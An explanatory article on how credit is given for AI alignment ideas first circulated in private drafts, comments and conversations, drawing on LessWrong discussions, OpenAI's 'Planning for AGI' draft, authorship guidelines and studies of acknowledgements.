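# Credit for alignment ideas first shared in private documents, comments and conversations

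## How alignment ideas circulate before publication

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI do what people want, and how to keep capable systems from causing serious harm when their goals differ from ours. The field is young, and much of it developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One of those strengths may be that journals have settled routines for recording who did what.

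Alignment researchers often share a new idea with a few chosen people before any public version exists. This private circulation can happen in a shared document, on a closed mailing list, at a workshop or over lunch. A public version may follow in a week or in several years, and sometimes it never does. Before it appears, a handful of people may have corrected the idea, renamed it or combined it with something else. The person who first had the idea (the originator) may not be the person whose name is on the write-up, the first public text that explains the idea fully enough for others to use and cite.

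### Public and private channels

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected about six thousand pieces of public alignment writing and sorted them by source. They found 707 manuscripts on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review, and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research that opened in 2018. Another 1,326 pieces came from blogs and personal websites, and 494 were transcripts of lectures and interviews. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, an older and much larger site for discussing rationality, AI and many other topics. They also collected some 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only as a baseline for comparison. Between 2017 and 2022, output across arXiv and the Alignment Forum grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400.

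Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so a conceptual idea, which one person can explain to another in a paragraph, is likely to reach the public as a forum post. Most of those posts had a single author or a team of fewer than five, while some arXiv papers had more than sixty. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the forum's emphasis on speed discourages large collaborations, and that some arXiv author lists may include people who did not earn authorship. Another cause they mention is that the forum did not let all users add a second author to a post until 2019. Before then, users without that feature could credit a collaborator only in the text.

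Private circulation is harder to measure. Kirchner and colleagues mention manuscripts and notes shared semi-publicly, informal talks, and instant messages. They attribute this mix to researchers' wish to exchange ideas quickly, but they think it leaves the research scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate. Their counts cover released text, and there is no matching count of documents and messages that stayed private.

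In the 2019 discussion *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (LessWrong and the Alignment Forum), a researcher described a public disagreement over a technical proposal that had moved to private online messages. The researcher estimated that the two people involved reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have through long public comments. Each could state things without justifying them and explain only the points on which they differed. However, the researcher doubted being able to follow the exchange when rereading it two months later. A summary was later posted publicly, which doesn't happen for most private conversations.

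Mailing lists are the oldest of these channels. Wei Dai is a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for decades. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he posted to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, before moving to LessWrong in 2009. Outsiders can search the archives of both lists. On a closed list, only members can check who wrote what and when, and a workshop or conversation may leave only someone's notes.

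### What counts as credit

Authorship puts a person's name on a work and makes that person answerable for it. An acknowledgement is a statement thanking or crediting someone who is not an author. A citation points to a particular earlier text, which the reader can look up. Some publications add a contribution statement describing what each named person did.

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay about badly explained research, gives credit in several ways on one page. According to its contribution statement, Olah did most of the writing and Carter the illustration. They thank Jennifer Daniel for help with the illustrations and 26 people for comments. One of the 26, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, also appears in the reference list for a 2015 text called *Interpretive Labor*. "Interpretive labor" is one of the essay's central terms, so a reader can look up what Van Nostrand had written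 on the subject. For most of the other 25, a reader can't tell whether their comments corrected punctuation or supplied the argument.

Priority is recognition as the first to have an idea or the first to publish it. In most of science, the two coincide closely enough that nobody has to choose between them. When ideas circulate privately, one person can have an idea in a conversation and another can publish it two years later, with or without knowing where it came from. Sometimes the people involved disclose this. Rob Bensinger opened a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site to LessWrong, by noting that it was a write-up of a point Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast, and that Nate Soares had helped edit it. A citation naming only Bensinger would credit him with Yudkowsky's point.

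Researchers need credit partly to earn a living, because people who hire or give grants can only judge work they can see and attach to a name. *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* lists "Maybe you should start posting?" among the most common things its author says when giving career advice. Some contributions are rewarded less than others. Olah and Carter argued that people who want to explain other researchers' ideas lack a career path because their colleagues don't regard explanation as a real research contribution. Credit also leads to invitations, including invitations to read other people's drafts.

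### Why drafts attract so many comments

In about January 2019, Dai posted a question to LessWrong titled *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*. Authors had been inviting Dai to comment on draft articles about AI safety, and the drafts quickly filled with discussion, often drawing ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some came from people who almost never took part in the public forums. Some comments only pointed out typos, but there was also a lot of substantive discussion, much of which stayed in the drafts because the author disagreed with it or had no room for it. Dai found this wasteful, preferred to comment in public, and had trouble understanding people who preferred to comment privately.

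The tenfold figure is one participant's impression from the drafts they happened to see. None of the seven answers disputed it, though, and Raemon, who works on LessWrong, called the problem major and said the site's team had thought about it a lot.

Raemon's own explanation was first that, for many drafts, a general sense of safety mattered more than literal secrecy. Some people do have secrets to keep, because they represent an organisation or are discussing an infohazard (true information whose spread could cause harm). Some documents also carry formal confidentiality rules. But even without secrets, a loosely worded remark in public attracts critics who miss the point or want to lower the speaker's standing. The speaker must then either spend hours defending something that was never the main idea, or stay silent and seem evasive. An author who picks the readers can avoid most of this.

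Another member of the team, habryka, argued that more collaborative ways of talking need more trust, and that a conversation usually settles near the lowest level for which *every pair* of participants has enough trust. Six people commenting on a draft make 15 pairs, while fifty people in a public thread make 1,225, and on habryka's account a few wary pairs can be enough to make the whole exchange less collaborative. He thought voting systems could soften the effect but doubted that software alone could remove it.

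Public writing also takes more effort. Lukas_Gloor estimated that polishing a comment for the public takes three to five times as long as writing a rough one, which often removes the motivation to comment at all. A writer can tell friends that an AI "might" do something elaborate without them concluding that the writer is sure of it, but in public the same claim needs tedious qualifications.

Several people pointed to the features of Google Docs. ESRogs valued being able to attach a comment to a specific line. Raemon suspected that giving each comment a location helps people keep track of an argument, much as a memory palace does. Raemon also noted that a blog author has to set aside time to turn comments into a second draft, while in a Google Doc the second draft happens more or less invisibly as the author goes along. This helps the text but obscures who contributed what, because an accepted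 suggestion becomes part of the author's text and the public never sees the document's version history.

One reply to ESRogs said that people invited to comment on a draft feel the author has specifically asked them to take part. Elo added that both author and commenter see a comment on a draft as an attempt to help, whereas people commenting on a LessWrong post often start from the position that the author is wrong. Elo also liked the "safety of draft-land", where a mistake has no long-term effects.

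The fullest defence of private refinement came from Thrasymachus, who practised and preferred it. Thrasymachus argued that an author usually knows who is likely to improve a piece, so opening it to everyone lowers the average quality of the feedback. An author who sends someone a draft also implicitly promises to take their criticism seriously, which nobody promises every stranger who comments on a public post. And an author can make an embarrassing mistake in front of six people rather than permanently on the internet. Thrasymachus thought the field benefits too, because a small network refines early work at low stakes, and the author's reputation then backs the assurance that the published piece is worth reading. As for the lost comments, a commenter could adapt a private remark into a public one, or stop commenting for authors who ignored the feedback.

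The defence is weak on that last point. Another participant replied that people don't in fact repost their private comments, and that an occasional reminder would not change their incentives. Reposting a comment is extra work for the commenter, while the author already has whatever was useful in it. Private discussion also puts people outside the circle at a disadvantage, because they can't find it through a search engine. Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* puts discoverability first among the reasons for talking in the open, since strangers with the same interests can find a public conversation by searching. More than half of the people who answered a question about how they found Felicifia, a philosophy forum, said they had stumbled on it through Google. The question could only reach people who had found the forum, so the answers show that search brings readers in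 but not how many it misses.

Thrasymachus saw one serious problem, which was that people who would be useful in such a network may have no way into it. The proposed remedy was for members to look out for such people. If Alice sees Bob make good remarks in public, she'll be more inclined to show him a draft next time.

The idea that good comments earn further invitations was meant to reassure, but it had the opposite effect on Dai, who reported worrying when commenting in Google Docs that a dumb remark might lose the next invitation. Missing an invitation could mean missing entire articles, because many drafts are published much later or never. Dai had gotten access to a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only by hearing of them by accident and asking. Making a first impression on people who never appeared on the public forums was also a strain.

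One participant had assumed that private spaces felt safer and called this a significant update, but knew of only one other person with the same experience. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had also felt it, but not strongly or often. Raemon expected to feel it among strangers or people of higher standing, but not at all among friends. So private drafts are probably more comfortable for authors and their friends than for commenters at the edge of the group.

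People at the edge also have the most to gain from visible credit. Well-known researchers get asked to read new drafts and hear ideas months early, while someone whose best contribution is a comment on a private document has little to show another author. Evan R. Murphy later suggested settings that would show comments only to the document's authors, or hide a commenter's name from other commenters. Either might ease commenters' anxiety, but both would also leave them with fewer witnesses, and fellow readers are best placed to confirm years later who raised a point first.

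### From the margin to the published text

A reader of a draft may highlight a sentence and write an objection beside it. Other invited readers can reply, so three people may have contributed to the point before the author reads it. The author can accept a suggested wording, rewrite the passage, cut it, argue back, or close the thread. When the author then copies the finished text to a forum or a website, the comments stay in the old document.

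Outsiders rarely see the private comments on a draft. One exception was in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shared a draft of a post about the company's plans for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans). One reader was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on alignment for many years. Soares later listed 23 passages in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, with the comments on each and the wording OpenAI published. He left out some of the draft text at Altman's request.

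A draft of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that progress on safety and progress on capabilities often have to come together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. In a comment, Soares agreed that the two are often connected, but objected that capabilities traditionally run far ahead. If capabilities progress paused, he wrote, there would be many years' worth of alignment work to catch up on. If it continued at the current ratio of capabilities to alignment, or even a slightly better one, "we die". The published version kept the passage nearly intact and added a sentence at the end: "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases."

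OpenAI seems to have absorbed Soares's comment about a ratio, which appears in the published text but not in the draft passage. But OpenAI thanked ten named people, including Soares, and its own team for reviewing drafts, and any of them could have made a similar remark. Altman could also have added the sentence unprompted. OpenAI's other edits give some reason for caution, because it also changed passages that Soares had merely approved. Soares's whole comment on the opening lines was "+1", yet OpenAI cut a sentence there that called AGI a shared triumph, so something besides these comments was driving the edits. If the new sentence did come from Soares, OpenAI made it much milder. Soares had warned that a slightly better ratio would still be fatal, while OpenAI wrote that the ratio should improve, without saying by how much.

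Soares complained that a promise in the draft to change plans if the risks of deployment grew was too vague. The published version is slightly more specific, with OpenAI promising to change its plans "around continuous deployment". The draft also argued that releasing weaker systems first would "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. Soares doubted that this would help with the problems that mattered. In the published version, OpenAI kept the plan but made the more modest claim that the releases "minimize" such situations. Another comment, on a sentence that referred back to OpenAI's approach to alignment, was that the approach basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned. OpenAI deleted the sentence. If it did so because of the comment, readers of the published version have no way to notice the comment's influence or credit it.

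Eight of the 23 passages were published unchanged. Soares had only praise for four of them and had raised doubts about the other four. One that he doubted was about the aim of sharing access to AGI widely, which he compared, in the early years of the technology, to putting "a nuclear bomb in every household". A reader of the OpenAI post could not tell from it that a reviewer had said this, and might take the thanks at the end as a sign of agreement.

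Soares concluded that Altman had deleted and rephrased text to leave room for more views, but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change position on the main disagreements. This is Soares's interpretation, and the published post doesn't explain the edits. Soares also took some of the blame, guessing that the comments had been too polite to show how much they disagreed, and added blunter versions when publishing them.

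Most commenters never publish anything of the kind, so readers don't see the objections that were rejected. Dai worried about this when comparing the research programme of Soares's institute with the approach of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Various people, some of them at the institute, had apparently looked into Christiano's approach without writing down their criticisms. Dai feared that it might look more promising to anyone judging from what was online only because it had received less scrutiny. This also affects credit, because whoever first publishes one of those criticisms will appear to have thought of it first.

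Olah and Carter observed that some people often have a much more developed version of an idea than the public has seen, partly because traditional outlets have no place for the better version.

### Comments on LessWrong's own drafts

Dai had also asked whether anyone was using a rough remedy that already existed. LessWrong let authors share drafts, and Dai thought it might be possible to make the comments on them public later. Raemon replied that the main thing Google Docs lacked was a way to publish the finished text and all its comments with one click. The LessWrong team was considering a more Docs-like editor but couldn't promise anything soon.

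In 2022 LessWrong released a collaborative editor that let several people edit a draft together, comment on particular lines, suggest changes and view earlier versions. They could also keep commenting after the author had published. The developers listed problems with the usual practice of drafting in Google Docs and copying the result across, including that valuable comments never reach the wider world. They fixed the copying and formatting problems, but comments were still visible only in editing mode, and only to people with permission to see them. Commenters also needed a LessWrong account, which made it harder for authors to get an outsider's opinion. In *Suggestion*, a thread asking for Google Docs-style comments on LessWrong posts, a user who had tried the editor found it pretty good and wanted the same thing on published posts.

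LessWrong replaced its text editor again in 2026. The announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, covers automatic saving, periodic copies of earlier versions and separate permissions for commenting and editing. It doesn't mention a way to publish a draft's comments with the post. Seven years after Dai's question, an author can hold the whole discussion of a draft on LessWrong, but the public still sees only the final text.

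Authors can now give an AI system the link to a draft, and it can comment on particular lines and suggest edits as an invited colleague would. The policy published with the editor requires authors to mark off any text that a language model wrote or substantially revised, but not text that a person wrote, even if a language model helped to discover or develop the arguments in it. An author can therefore take an objection from an AI's comment, reword it, and publish it under their name alone, without a label.

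## How authors acknowledge private contributions

Authors can credit people who helped with a draft in several ways. The form of credit that most benefits a helper's career is often not the most useful to later readers who want to know where an idea came from.

Co-authorship brings the largest reward because databases file each paper under its authors' names, where employers and funders can find it. Readers can also see who took responsibility for the paper, and the order of the names may indicate the authors' roles. Salandra, Miraldo and Criscuolo note in *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* (2026) that in medicine, the early-career scientist who carried out the work usually comes first and a senior scientist last. Other groups list their names alphabetically. Readers can't tell from either order which author had the idea.

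A contribution statement gives more detail about who did what. Many publishers now use CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles that the open-access publisher PLOS introduced in 2016. One of the roles is "conceptualization", so readers can see which authors worked on the ideas, but not who had which idea. Authors can also describe their roles in their own words. *Acknowledgements are not just thank you notes* (Paul-Hus and Desrochers, 2019) quotes a clinical medicine paper in which two people, identified by initials, "were responsible for conception of the idea". If a paper has only one idea, a statement like this is enough to identify who came up with it.

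An author can also put the credit beside the claim, in a sentence or footnote such as "X suggested this in conversation". Bensinger did this for a whole post by telling readers at the top that the point was Yudkowsky's. This form is the most useful for tracing an idea, because it links one person to one idea and shows that the idea was shared in conversation. But X doesn't get a publication, and a future employer is unlikely to see the footnote.

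A general list of thanks, such as the 26 names in *Research Debt*, is quicker to write but much less informative. If the author thanks nobody, the reader can't even tell whether anyone helped. The author may have worked alone, forgotten a conversation, or had helpers who asked to stay anonymous.

### Nineteen names on one paper

Alignment researchers took several of their standard terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training a neural network is a search for a model that scores well on an objective the programmers specified. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if the resulting model is itself an optimizer, which searches through possible plans for ones that score well on its own objective. They called this "mesa-optimization", and the problem of making the model's objective match the training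 objective "inner alignment". In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors, it may head for other red objects instead.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" has five authors. According to a note, the first four (Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse) contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, so readers know not to treat Hubinger as the main author just because Hubinger's name comes first. The note covers how much each of them contributed, but not who thought of the inner alignment problem or who coined the word "mesa-optimization". The fifth author, Scott Garrabrant, is not included in the note and is listed last, despite coming first alphabetically. Garrabrant's contribution must have differed from the others' in some way, but the author list doesn't show how.

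The authors then give "special thanks" to 14 people, including Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger, and to everyone else who gave feedback on earlier versions. A reader can conclude that earlier versions circulated, that these 14 people probably helped more than those who aren't named, and that at least some of them read the paper before June 2019. The authors don't connect any of the 14 to a particular idea, so a reader can't tell whether one of them supplied an argument or objected to one that the authors kept.

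Jan Leike's case shows how much more clearly authors credit published ideas than private feedback. Leike, one of the 14, was also the lead author of an earlier paper on training AI systems with learned reward models. Hubinger and colleagues discuss that paper by name, borrow its concept of a "reward-result gap", and present the problem of misaligned mesa-optimizers as one kind of such gap. A footnote credits the same paper with a related idea, the objective one would recover by working backwards perfectly from a system's behaviour. Readers can therefore check what Hubinger and colleagues took from Leike's published work, but not what, if anything, they took from Leike's feedback.

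Another footnote discusses "optimization daemons", an older name for a similar concept. Hubinger and colleagues cite a page about it on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment ideas, and add that the term "came out of discussions regarding the nature of humans and evolution". The footnote doesn't name the people in those discussions, so a reader has to look elsewhere for the originator.

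Authors don't need much space to say exactly what someone contributed. Paul-Hus and Desrochers quote an earth science paper that thanks Fan-Chi Lin for providing a particular set of measurements for comparison, and three other people for "informative discussion". The other three probably supplied ideas, but the reader can't tell what those ideas were. Suggestions are harder to credit than measurements, which have an obvious description and owner. The author has to remember what the suggestion was, decide how much it mattered, and admit in print that it came from somebody else.

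### Three sets of rules

When Chris Olah wrote the essay *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019), he knew of several collaborations that had ended, and of people who had left teams, because of hurt feelings over credit. Olah thought most of these problems came from mistakes rather than malice, so much of the essay's advice is about habits.

The most demanding practice is to check with anyone who could plausibly be an author, or who might feel they should be, even if the other authors disagree. Nobody should settle authorship in private. In doubtful cases Olah would share the credit, because leaving out someone who deserves it often does more harm than including someone who doesn't. Authors should thank anyone they remember having a significant conversation with about the research, and they should not reveal another person's unpublished work, or merge it into their own, without consent.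 They should also remember that they probably overestimate their own contributions.

Some of the advice is about record-keeping, which may be the most valuable part for private drafts because it saves the author from reconstructing a year of conversations just before publication. Olah suggests keeping a running list of people to thank in the draft itself, and writing collaborators' names in working notes so that the author can later see who was supplying ideas at the time. Co-authors should agree on a contribution statement before they discuss the order of names, because people often care most about getting credit for one specific thing they did.

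Olah also argues that credit isn't zero-sum, and that authors lose nothing by thanking people. But the more freely an author thanks people, the less a reader learns from any one name. Olah's own acknowledgements have this problem. They separate conversations that shaped Olah's thinking (with Michael Page and Catherine Olsson) from advice during a difficult situation (from Michael Nielsen), which is more than most lists do. Olah then thanks 23 people together for comments and feedback. A reader can't tell whether any of them suggested one of the principles, although the last line traces the essay's phrase "pool of goodwill" to a phrase of the novelist Marilynne Robinson's. Olah's partial remedy is to use stronger language for the people who helped more.

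Anyone can join ARBOR, an open project on how AI reasoning models work. Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models* says that professors and people in industry can take part through public discussion boards. Strangers who work together this way have no shared laboratory customs, so the organisers wrote a page called *Credit and authorship*. It makes the owner of each project responsible for the author list. It recommends authorship for anyone who made a significant contribution that is part of the write-up, but not for someone who only put their name on a project page or corrected a typo.

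Most of the ARBOR page consists of five invented cases, which are more helpful than the rule:

- Two college students help a graduate student run a series of experiments, and both become authors.
- "Amateur Z" joins a postdoc's project, puts in a lot of time and has an idea that makes everyone rethink it. The postdoc invites Z to become a co-owner, and they end up as joint first authors. An artist who drops in late and draws diagrams for the paper also becomes an author.
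- "Professor Plum" writes a page of notes, records a few results and forgets about them. An undergraduate finds the notes three months later, takes the project over after a conversation with Plum, and becomes first author. Plum does little more than copyedit the paper but remains an author, because the original results and ideas were important to it.
- Plum notices that two separate teams have found the same phenomenon and introduces them. The teams publish together, and Plum gets "a hearty acknowledgment".
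- Martin asks a research question, makes encouraging comments and suggests a name for a phenomenon. Three other people do the work. They thank Martin but don't make him an author.

Without Professor Plum's introduction, the two teams might never have realised how strong their combined evidence was, while the paper could presumably have managed with plainer diagrams than the artist's. But only the diagrams are visible to readers. A rule that rewards whatever is "part of the write-up" therefore favours visible contributions over many private comments, such as an objection that persuades an author to delete a bad section.

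The third set of rules comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has done more than most bodies to define authorship. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
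3. final approval of the published version;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by helping to resolve any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Someone who meets some but not all of the four ICMJE authorship criteria should get an acknowledgement that specifies what they did. Everyone who meets the first criterion should have the opportunity to meet the second and third, so that a senior researcher can't withhold the manuscript from a junior colleague and then deny them authorship because they didn't review it. Journals should also require written permission from anyone the authors thank, since readers may take thanks as an endorsement. Soares's published comments on the OpenAI draft show why someone might care about appearing to endorse a paper. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* gives similar advice and adds that CRediT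 roles can help clarify what the lesser contributors did.

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, and its list of changes does not include the authorship criteria. The recommendations are for medical journals, and nobody enforces them on forum posts. Even in medicine, journals don't judge authorship disputes. ICMJE refers these to the institution where the work was done. Someone who writes alignment posts in their spare time has no such institution. Olah recommends a neutral third party and ARBOR offers advice from senior academics, but both depend on everyone involved being willing to listen.

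### Citing a conversation

If a specific idea came from a private exchange, the author can cite the exchange. The main citation styles allow this but keep the exchange out of the reference list. According to Victoria University's *APA 7th Referencing*, American Psychological Association style defines personal communications as sources that readers can't recover, including emails, telephone conversations and messages from discussion groups without an archive, and authors cite them only in the text. By this definition, a comment in a private Google Doc is a personal communication, while a message to the SL4 mailing list, whose archive anyone can search, is an ordinary source.

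The University of Queensland's *Chicago 18th edition author-date* tells authors who cite a conversation to identify the person fully in the text and add a date. In Chicago's footnote style, the conversation goes in the text or a note and rarely in the bibliography, according to the university's *Chicago 18th edition notes and bibliography*. One example is a Facebook message, cited with the sender's name and the exact day.

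Medical journals are stricter about citing personal communications. ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* advises authors to avoid them unless they provide essential information that no public source has. An author who cites one should give the source's name and the date of the communication. For scientific articles, the author should also get the source's written permission and confirmation that the statement is accurate.

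Olah wants authors to cite private correspondence or unpublished work that helped or influenced a paper, and points out that BibTeX, a common program for managing references, has a category for miscellaneous items. Using that category puts a conversation in the reference list alongside the papers. This matters because citation databases are built from reference lists, so someone named only in the running text doesn't gain a citation. The usual styles keep conversations out of the list, reasonably, because it should lead readers to things they can read. A name and a date in the text are still very useful to anyone tracing an idea later, who then knows whom to ask and which week's messages to search. If the author has followed ICMJE's advice, the person named has also already agreed that the statement is accurate.

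### One draft and five people

Suppose A drafts a document about a new way for AI training to go wrong and shares it with a few people. B comments with a counterexample, which A turns into a section. C suggests the name A uses for the problem. D fixes typos. E had voiced a similar idea a year earlier. The three sets of rules don't cover this exact case, but they give fairly clear guidance on most of it.

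| Person | Olah | *Credit and authorship* | ICMJE |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (counterexample) | A asks B about authorship and leans towards yes | Author | A gives B the chance to qualify as an author |
| C (name) | Thanks | Thanks | Thanks that specify the contribution |
| D (typos) | Thanks at A's discretion | Not an author | Thanks for proofreading |
| E, if A used E's idea | E's consent and a citation, perhaps authorship | Author if the idea was important to the work | A chance to qualify if the contribution was substantial, otherwise thanks |
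| E, if A did not | A note about E's earlier idea, if A learns of it | No clear rule | No claim to authorship |

B has a strong claim to authorship everywhere, but ICMJE would require B to approve the final text and share responsibility for all of it, and someone who has only supplied a counterexample may not believe the rest. If B declines, A should thank B specifically for the counterexample. ARBOR's organisers don't set this condition, but they warn contributors not to expect authorship for every comment. B is probably an author but not a joint first author, since Amateur Z had put in a lot of time as well as having a good idea. If B were a language model, ICMJE would rule out authorship, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the work, and would require A to disclose how it was used. LessWrong's policy, by contrast, lets A rewrite a model's argument and publish it without a label.

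C's situation is almost the same as Martin's. Naming a problem is different from discovering it, and a word of thanks seems about right at publication. It may look less generous ten years later if the name has caught on and everyone who uses it cites A. A could record who chose the name by adding four words: "Thanks to C, who suggested the name". ICMJE expects that much detail, and a contribution statement of the kind Olah recommends could include it. D's case is easy, because ICMJE lists proofreading among the contributions that deserve acknowledgement but don't earn authorship by themselves. But if A writes "Thanks to B, C and D for comments", all three receive credit and readers can't tell that one of them supplied a section.

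E's case is hard because it depends on whether the idea reached A, which readers can't observe. If it did, E resembles Professor Plum, whose early notes earned authorship on a paper that someone else wrote. But Plum left a page of notes and some results, and the undergraduate talked to Plum before taking over. A remark over lunch is much less than that, and closer to Martin's question. Olah considers building on unpublished work a warning sign in itself, and A should get E's consent before publishing anything that belongs to E. If the idea never reached A, then E contributed nothing to A's document, even if E had the idea first. The rules for authors and contributors cover who helped to make a text and don't address priority. A could still add a sentence about E's earlier version after learning of it, as Olah's advice to accept corrections about missed citations would suggest. It is also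 possible that A heard the idea, forgot hearing it, and sincerely reports having thought of it alone.

### What acknowledgements record

Researchers have studied acknowledgements for about fifty years, mostly in ordinary scientific journals rather than on alignment forums, and for a long time the samples were small. *Making visible the invisible through the analysis of acknowledgements in the humanities* (2017) summarises several of the earlier studies. McCain found that 59% of acknowledgements in 241 experimental genetics papers from 1988 referred to access to research-related information. Díaz-Faes and Bordons analysed the wording of 1,491 acknowledgements from papers by scientists in Spain. They found that thanks for discussion and comments predominated in statistics and economics, while evolutionary biologists more often thanked people for technical help.

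*Beyond funding* (Paul-Hus, Díaz-Faes and colleagues, 2017) examined a much larger set, 1,009,411 acknowledgements from papers published in 2015, to see which disciplines used the most frequent phrases. Chemists, physicists and engineers wrote more about technical support, and social scientists wrote more about comments from colleagues, editors and reviewers. Conceptual alignment research has no samples to process and often no equipment, so its acknowledgements probably resemble those of the theoretical and social fields. If so, most of the help it receives is the kind authors describe most vaguely.

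Paul-Hus and Desrochers then read 3,754 sentences from the same collection to see what the words meant in context. Only 13% were about communication with peers, which covers discussion, comments and peer review. Adding help with analysis, materials and writing brought the total for contributions to 50%. More than 40% were about money, conflicts of interest, ethics approval or disclaimers, such as the standard statement that the funders had no role in the study. These percentages depend partly on how the sentences were selected. The researchers chose sentences containing 20 particular words, some of them because they are common in disclaimers, and their database includes an acknowledgement only if it mentions funding. Acknowledgements in an unfunded blog post would look different. Funding doesn't explain the vague wording, though. In one example, the authors thank two people "for their contribution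 during various stages of the paper preparation" without saying what they contributed.

Schemes for classifying contributions can leave out ideas that came from people who are only acknowledged. *Dissecting the Gender Divide* (Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano, 2025) compared 122,072 authors with 63,343 people thanked in 19,885 PLOS papers. It grouped the authors' roles into six categories, including conceptualization, and the roles of the people thanked into four: investigation and analysis, materials and resources, writing, and peer communication. The second list omits conceptualization because acknowledgements don't typically mention it. If someone supplies a paper's central idea in conversation and is thanked for a "helpful discussion", a researcher using this scheme will classify the contribution as peer communication, like any other helpful discussion.

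Kusumegi and colleagues mainly studied who becomes an author and who is only thanked. Among people credited with investigation and analysis, about 70% of men were authors, against 65% of women. They also compared pairs of collaborators who had done the same kind of work. In investigation and analysis, highly cited researchers were more likely to be authors than their less cited colleagues, and this held when a highly cited woman worked with a less cited man. This doesn't prove that the less cited colleagues lost credit they had earned. Two people can both help with "analysis" while one does ten times as much, and the study inferred the roles of people thanked from single words such as "help" and "data". But the result fits an old suspicion that the same contribution earns more credit when it comes from someone important. If so, commenters at the edge of an alignment circle, who most need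 the credit, would be less likely to get it.

Omissions are harder to measure because a published paper doesn't show who was left out of its acknowledgements. Salandra and colleagues studied them in updated reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's handbook requires the authors who update a review to acknowledge anyone who worked on the previous edition as an author but has since left the team. The researchers could therefore identify who should have been thanked and check whether they were. Of 2,091 updated reviews, 956 had lost at least one author. In 381 of those (40%), the acknowledgements left out at least one departed author. In total, 621 of 1,732 departed authors (36%) were not acknowledged.

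Most of these omissions look like carelessness. About 88% of the forgotten contributors were in reviews that mentioned none of their former authors, so few teams thanked some former colleagues and skipped others. Omissions were more common in larger teams. Women were no more likely than men to be left out, but the odds of omission were 1.17 times as high for non-White contributors as for White ones, a difference the researchers traced mainly to weaker acknowledgement practice in reviews led from Asia, South America and Africa. Written guidance didn't appear to help much. The share of reviews with an omission was 41% before 2014, when the researchers estimate the rule became well known within Cochrane, and 39% from then on.

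Forty percent is a surprisingly high failure rate for such an easy task. The names were on the front page of the previous edition, and nobody had to remember a conversation or judge whether a remark had mattered. An alignment researcher finishing a post after months of comments, calls and lunches has a much harder job and usually no handbook. On the other hand, some Cochrane authors may have thought that their former colleagues already had credit, because the earlier edition still carried their names. Someone who commented on a private draft has no such credit, so a considerate author may take more care to thank them. The Cochrane figure can't be carried over to alignment posts, but it gives reason to doubt that people left out of the thanks contributed nothing. Paul-Hus and colleagues also report an earlier finding by Laudel that a significant portion of contributions to scientific collaborations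 earned neither authorship nor an acknowledgement.

Some researchers have nevertheless proposed counting acknowledgements as a measure of influence. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science* (2022) cites an argument by Giles and Councill that thanks for discussion and comments, like citations, could help to measure a person's intellectual contribution. Paul-Hus and colleagues describe a later study of 526,930 acknowledgements in computer science, mathematics and statistics, which found that people who were thanked more also tended to have a higher h-index, a common measure of how much others cite someone's work. This could mean that people with good ideas share them generously, but it could equally mean that authors like to be seen thanking famous colleagues, a motive that Salandra and colleagues also mention. A count of thanks can't separate these explanations,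 and it gives D's typo corrections the same weight as B's counterexample.

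## When consent or confidentiality limits who can be named

Sometimes an author knows whom to thank but can't print the name, most simply because the person would rather not be named. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, asked respondents for permission to list them, and 18 did not give it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system for dangerous AI abilities, thanks 27 people by name, then thanks "personnel from various governments" and staff at AI companies without naming them. It gives no reason, but people in such jobs often can't speak freely in public.

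Other contributors don't want to look as if they agree with the paper. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 32 workshop participants "and others", and says they do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. One of those listed is Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, whose name could make a proposal seem better supported than it is. The respondents named in the 2023 survey agreed to be listed after completing it but had not seen the manuscript, so their consent can't have meant that they approved of its conclusions. A disclaimer makes it easier for contributors to accept thanks, but readers still can't tell which of the 32 people objected, or to what.

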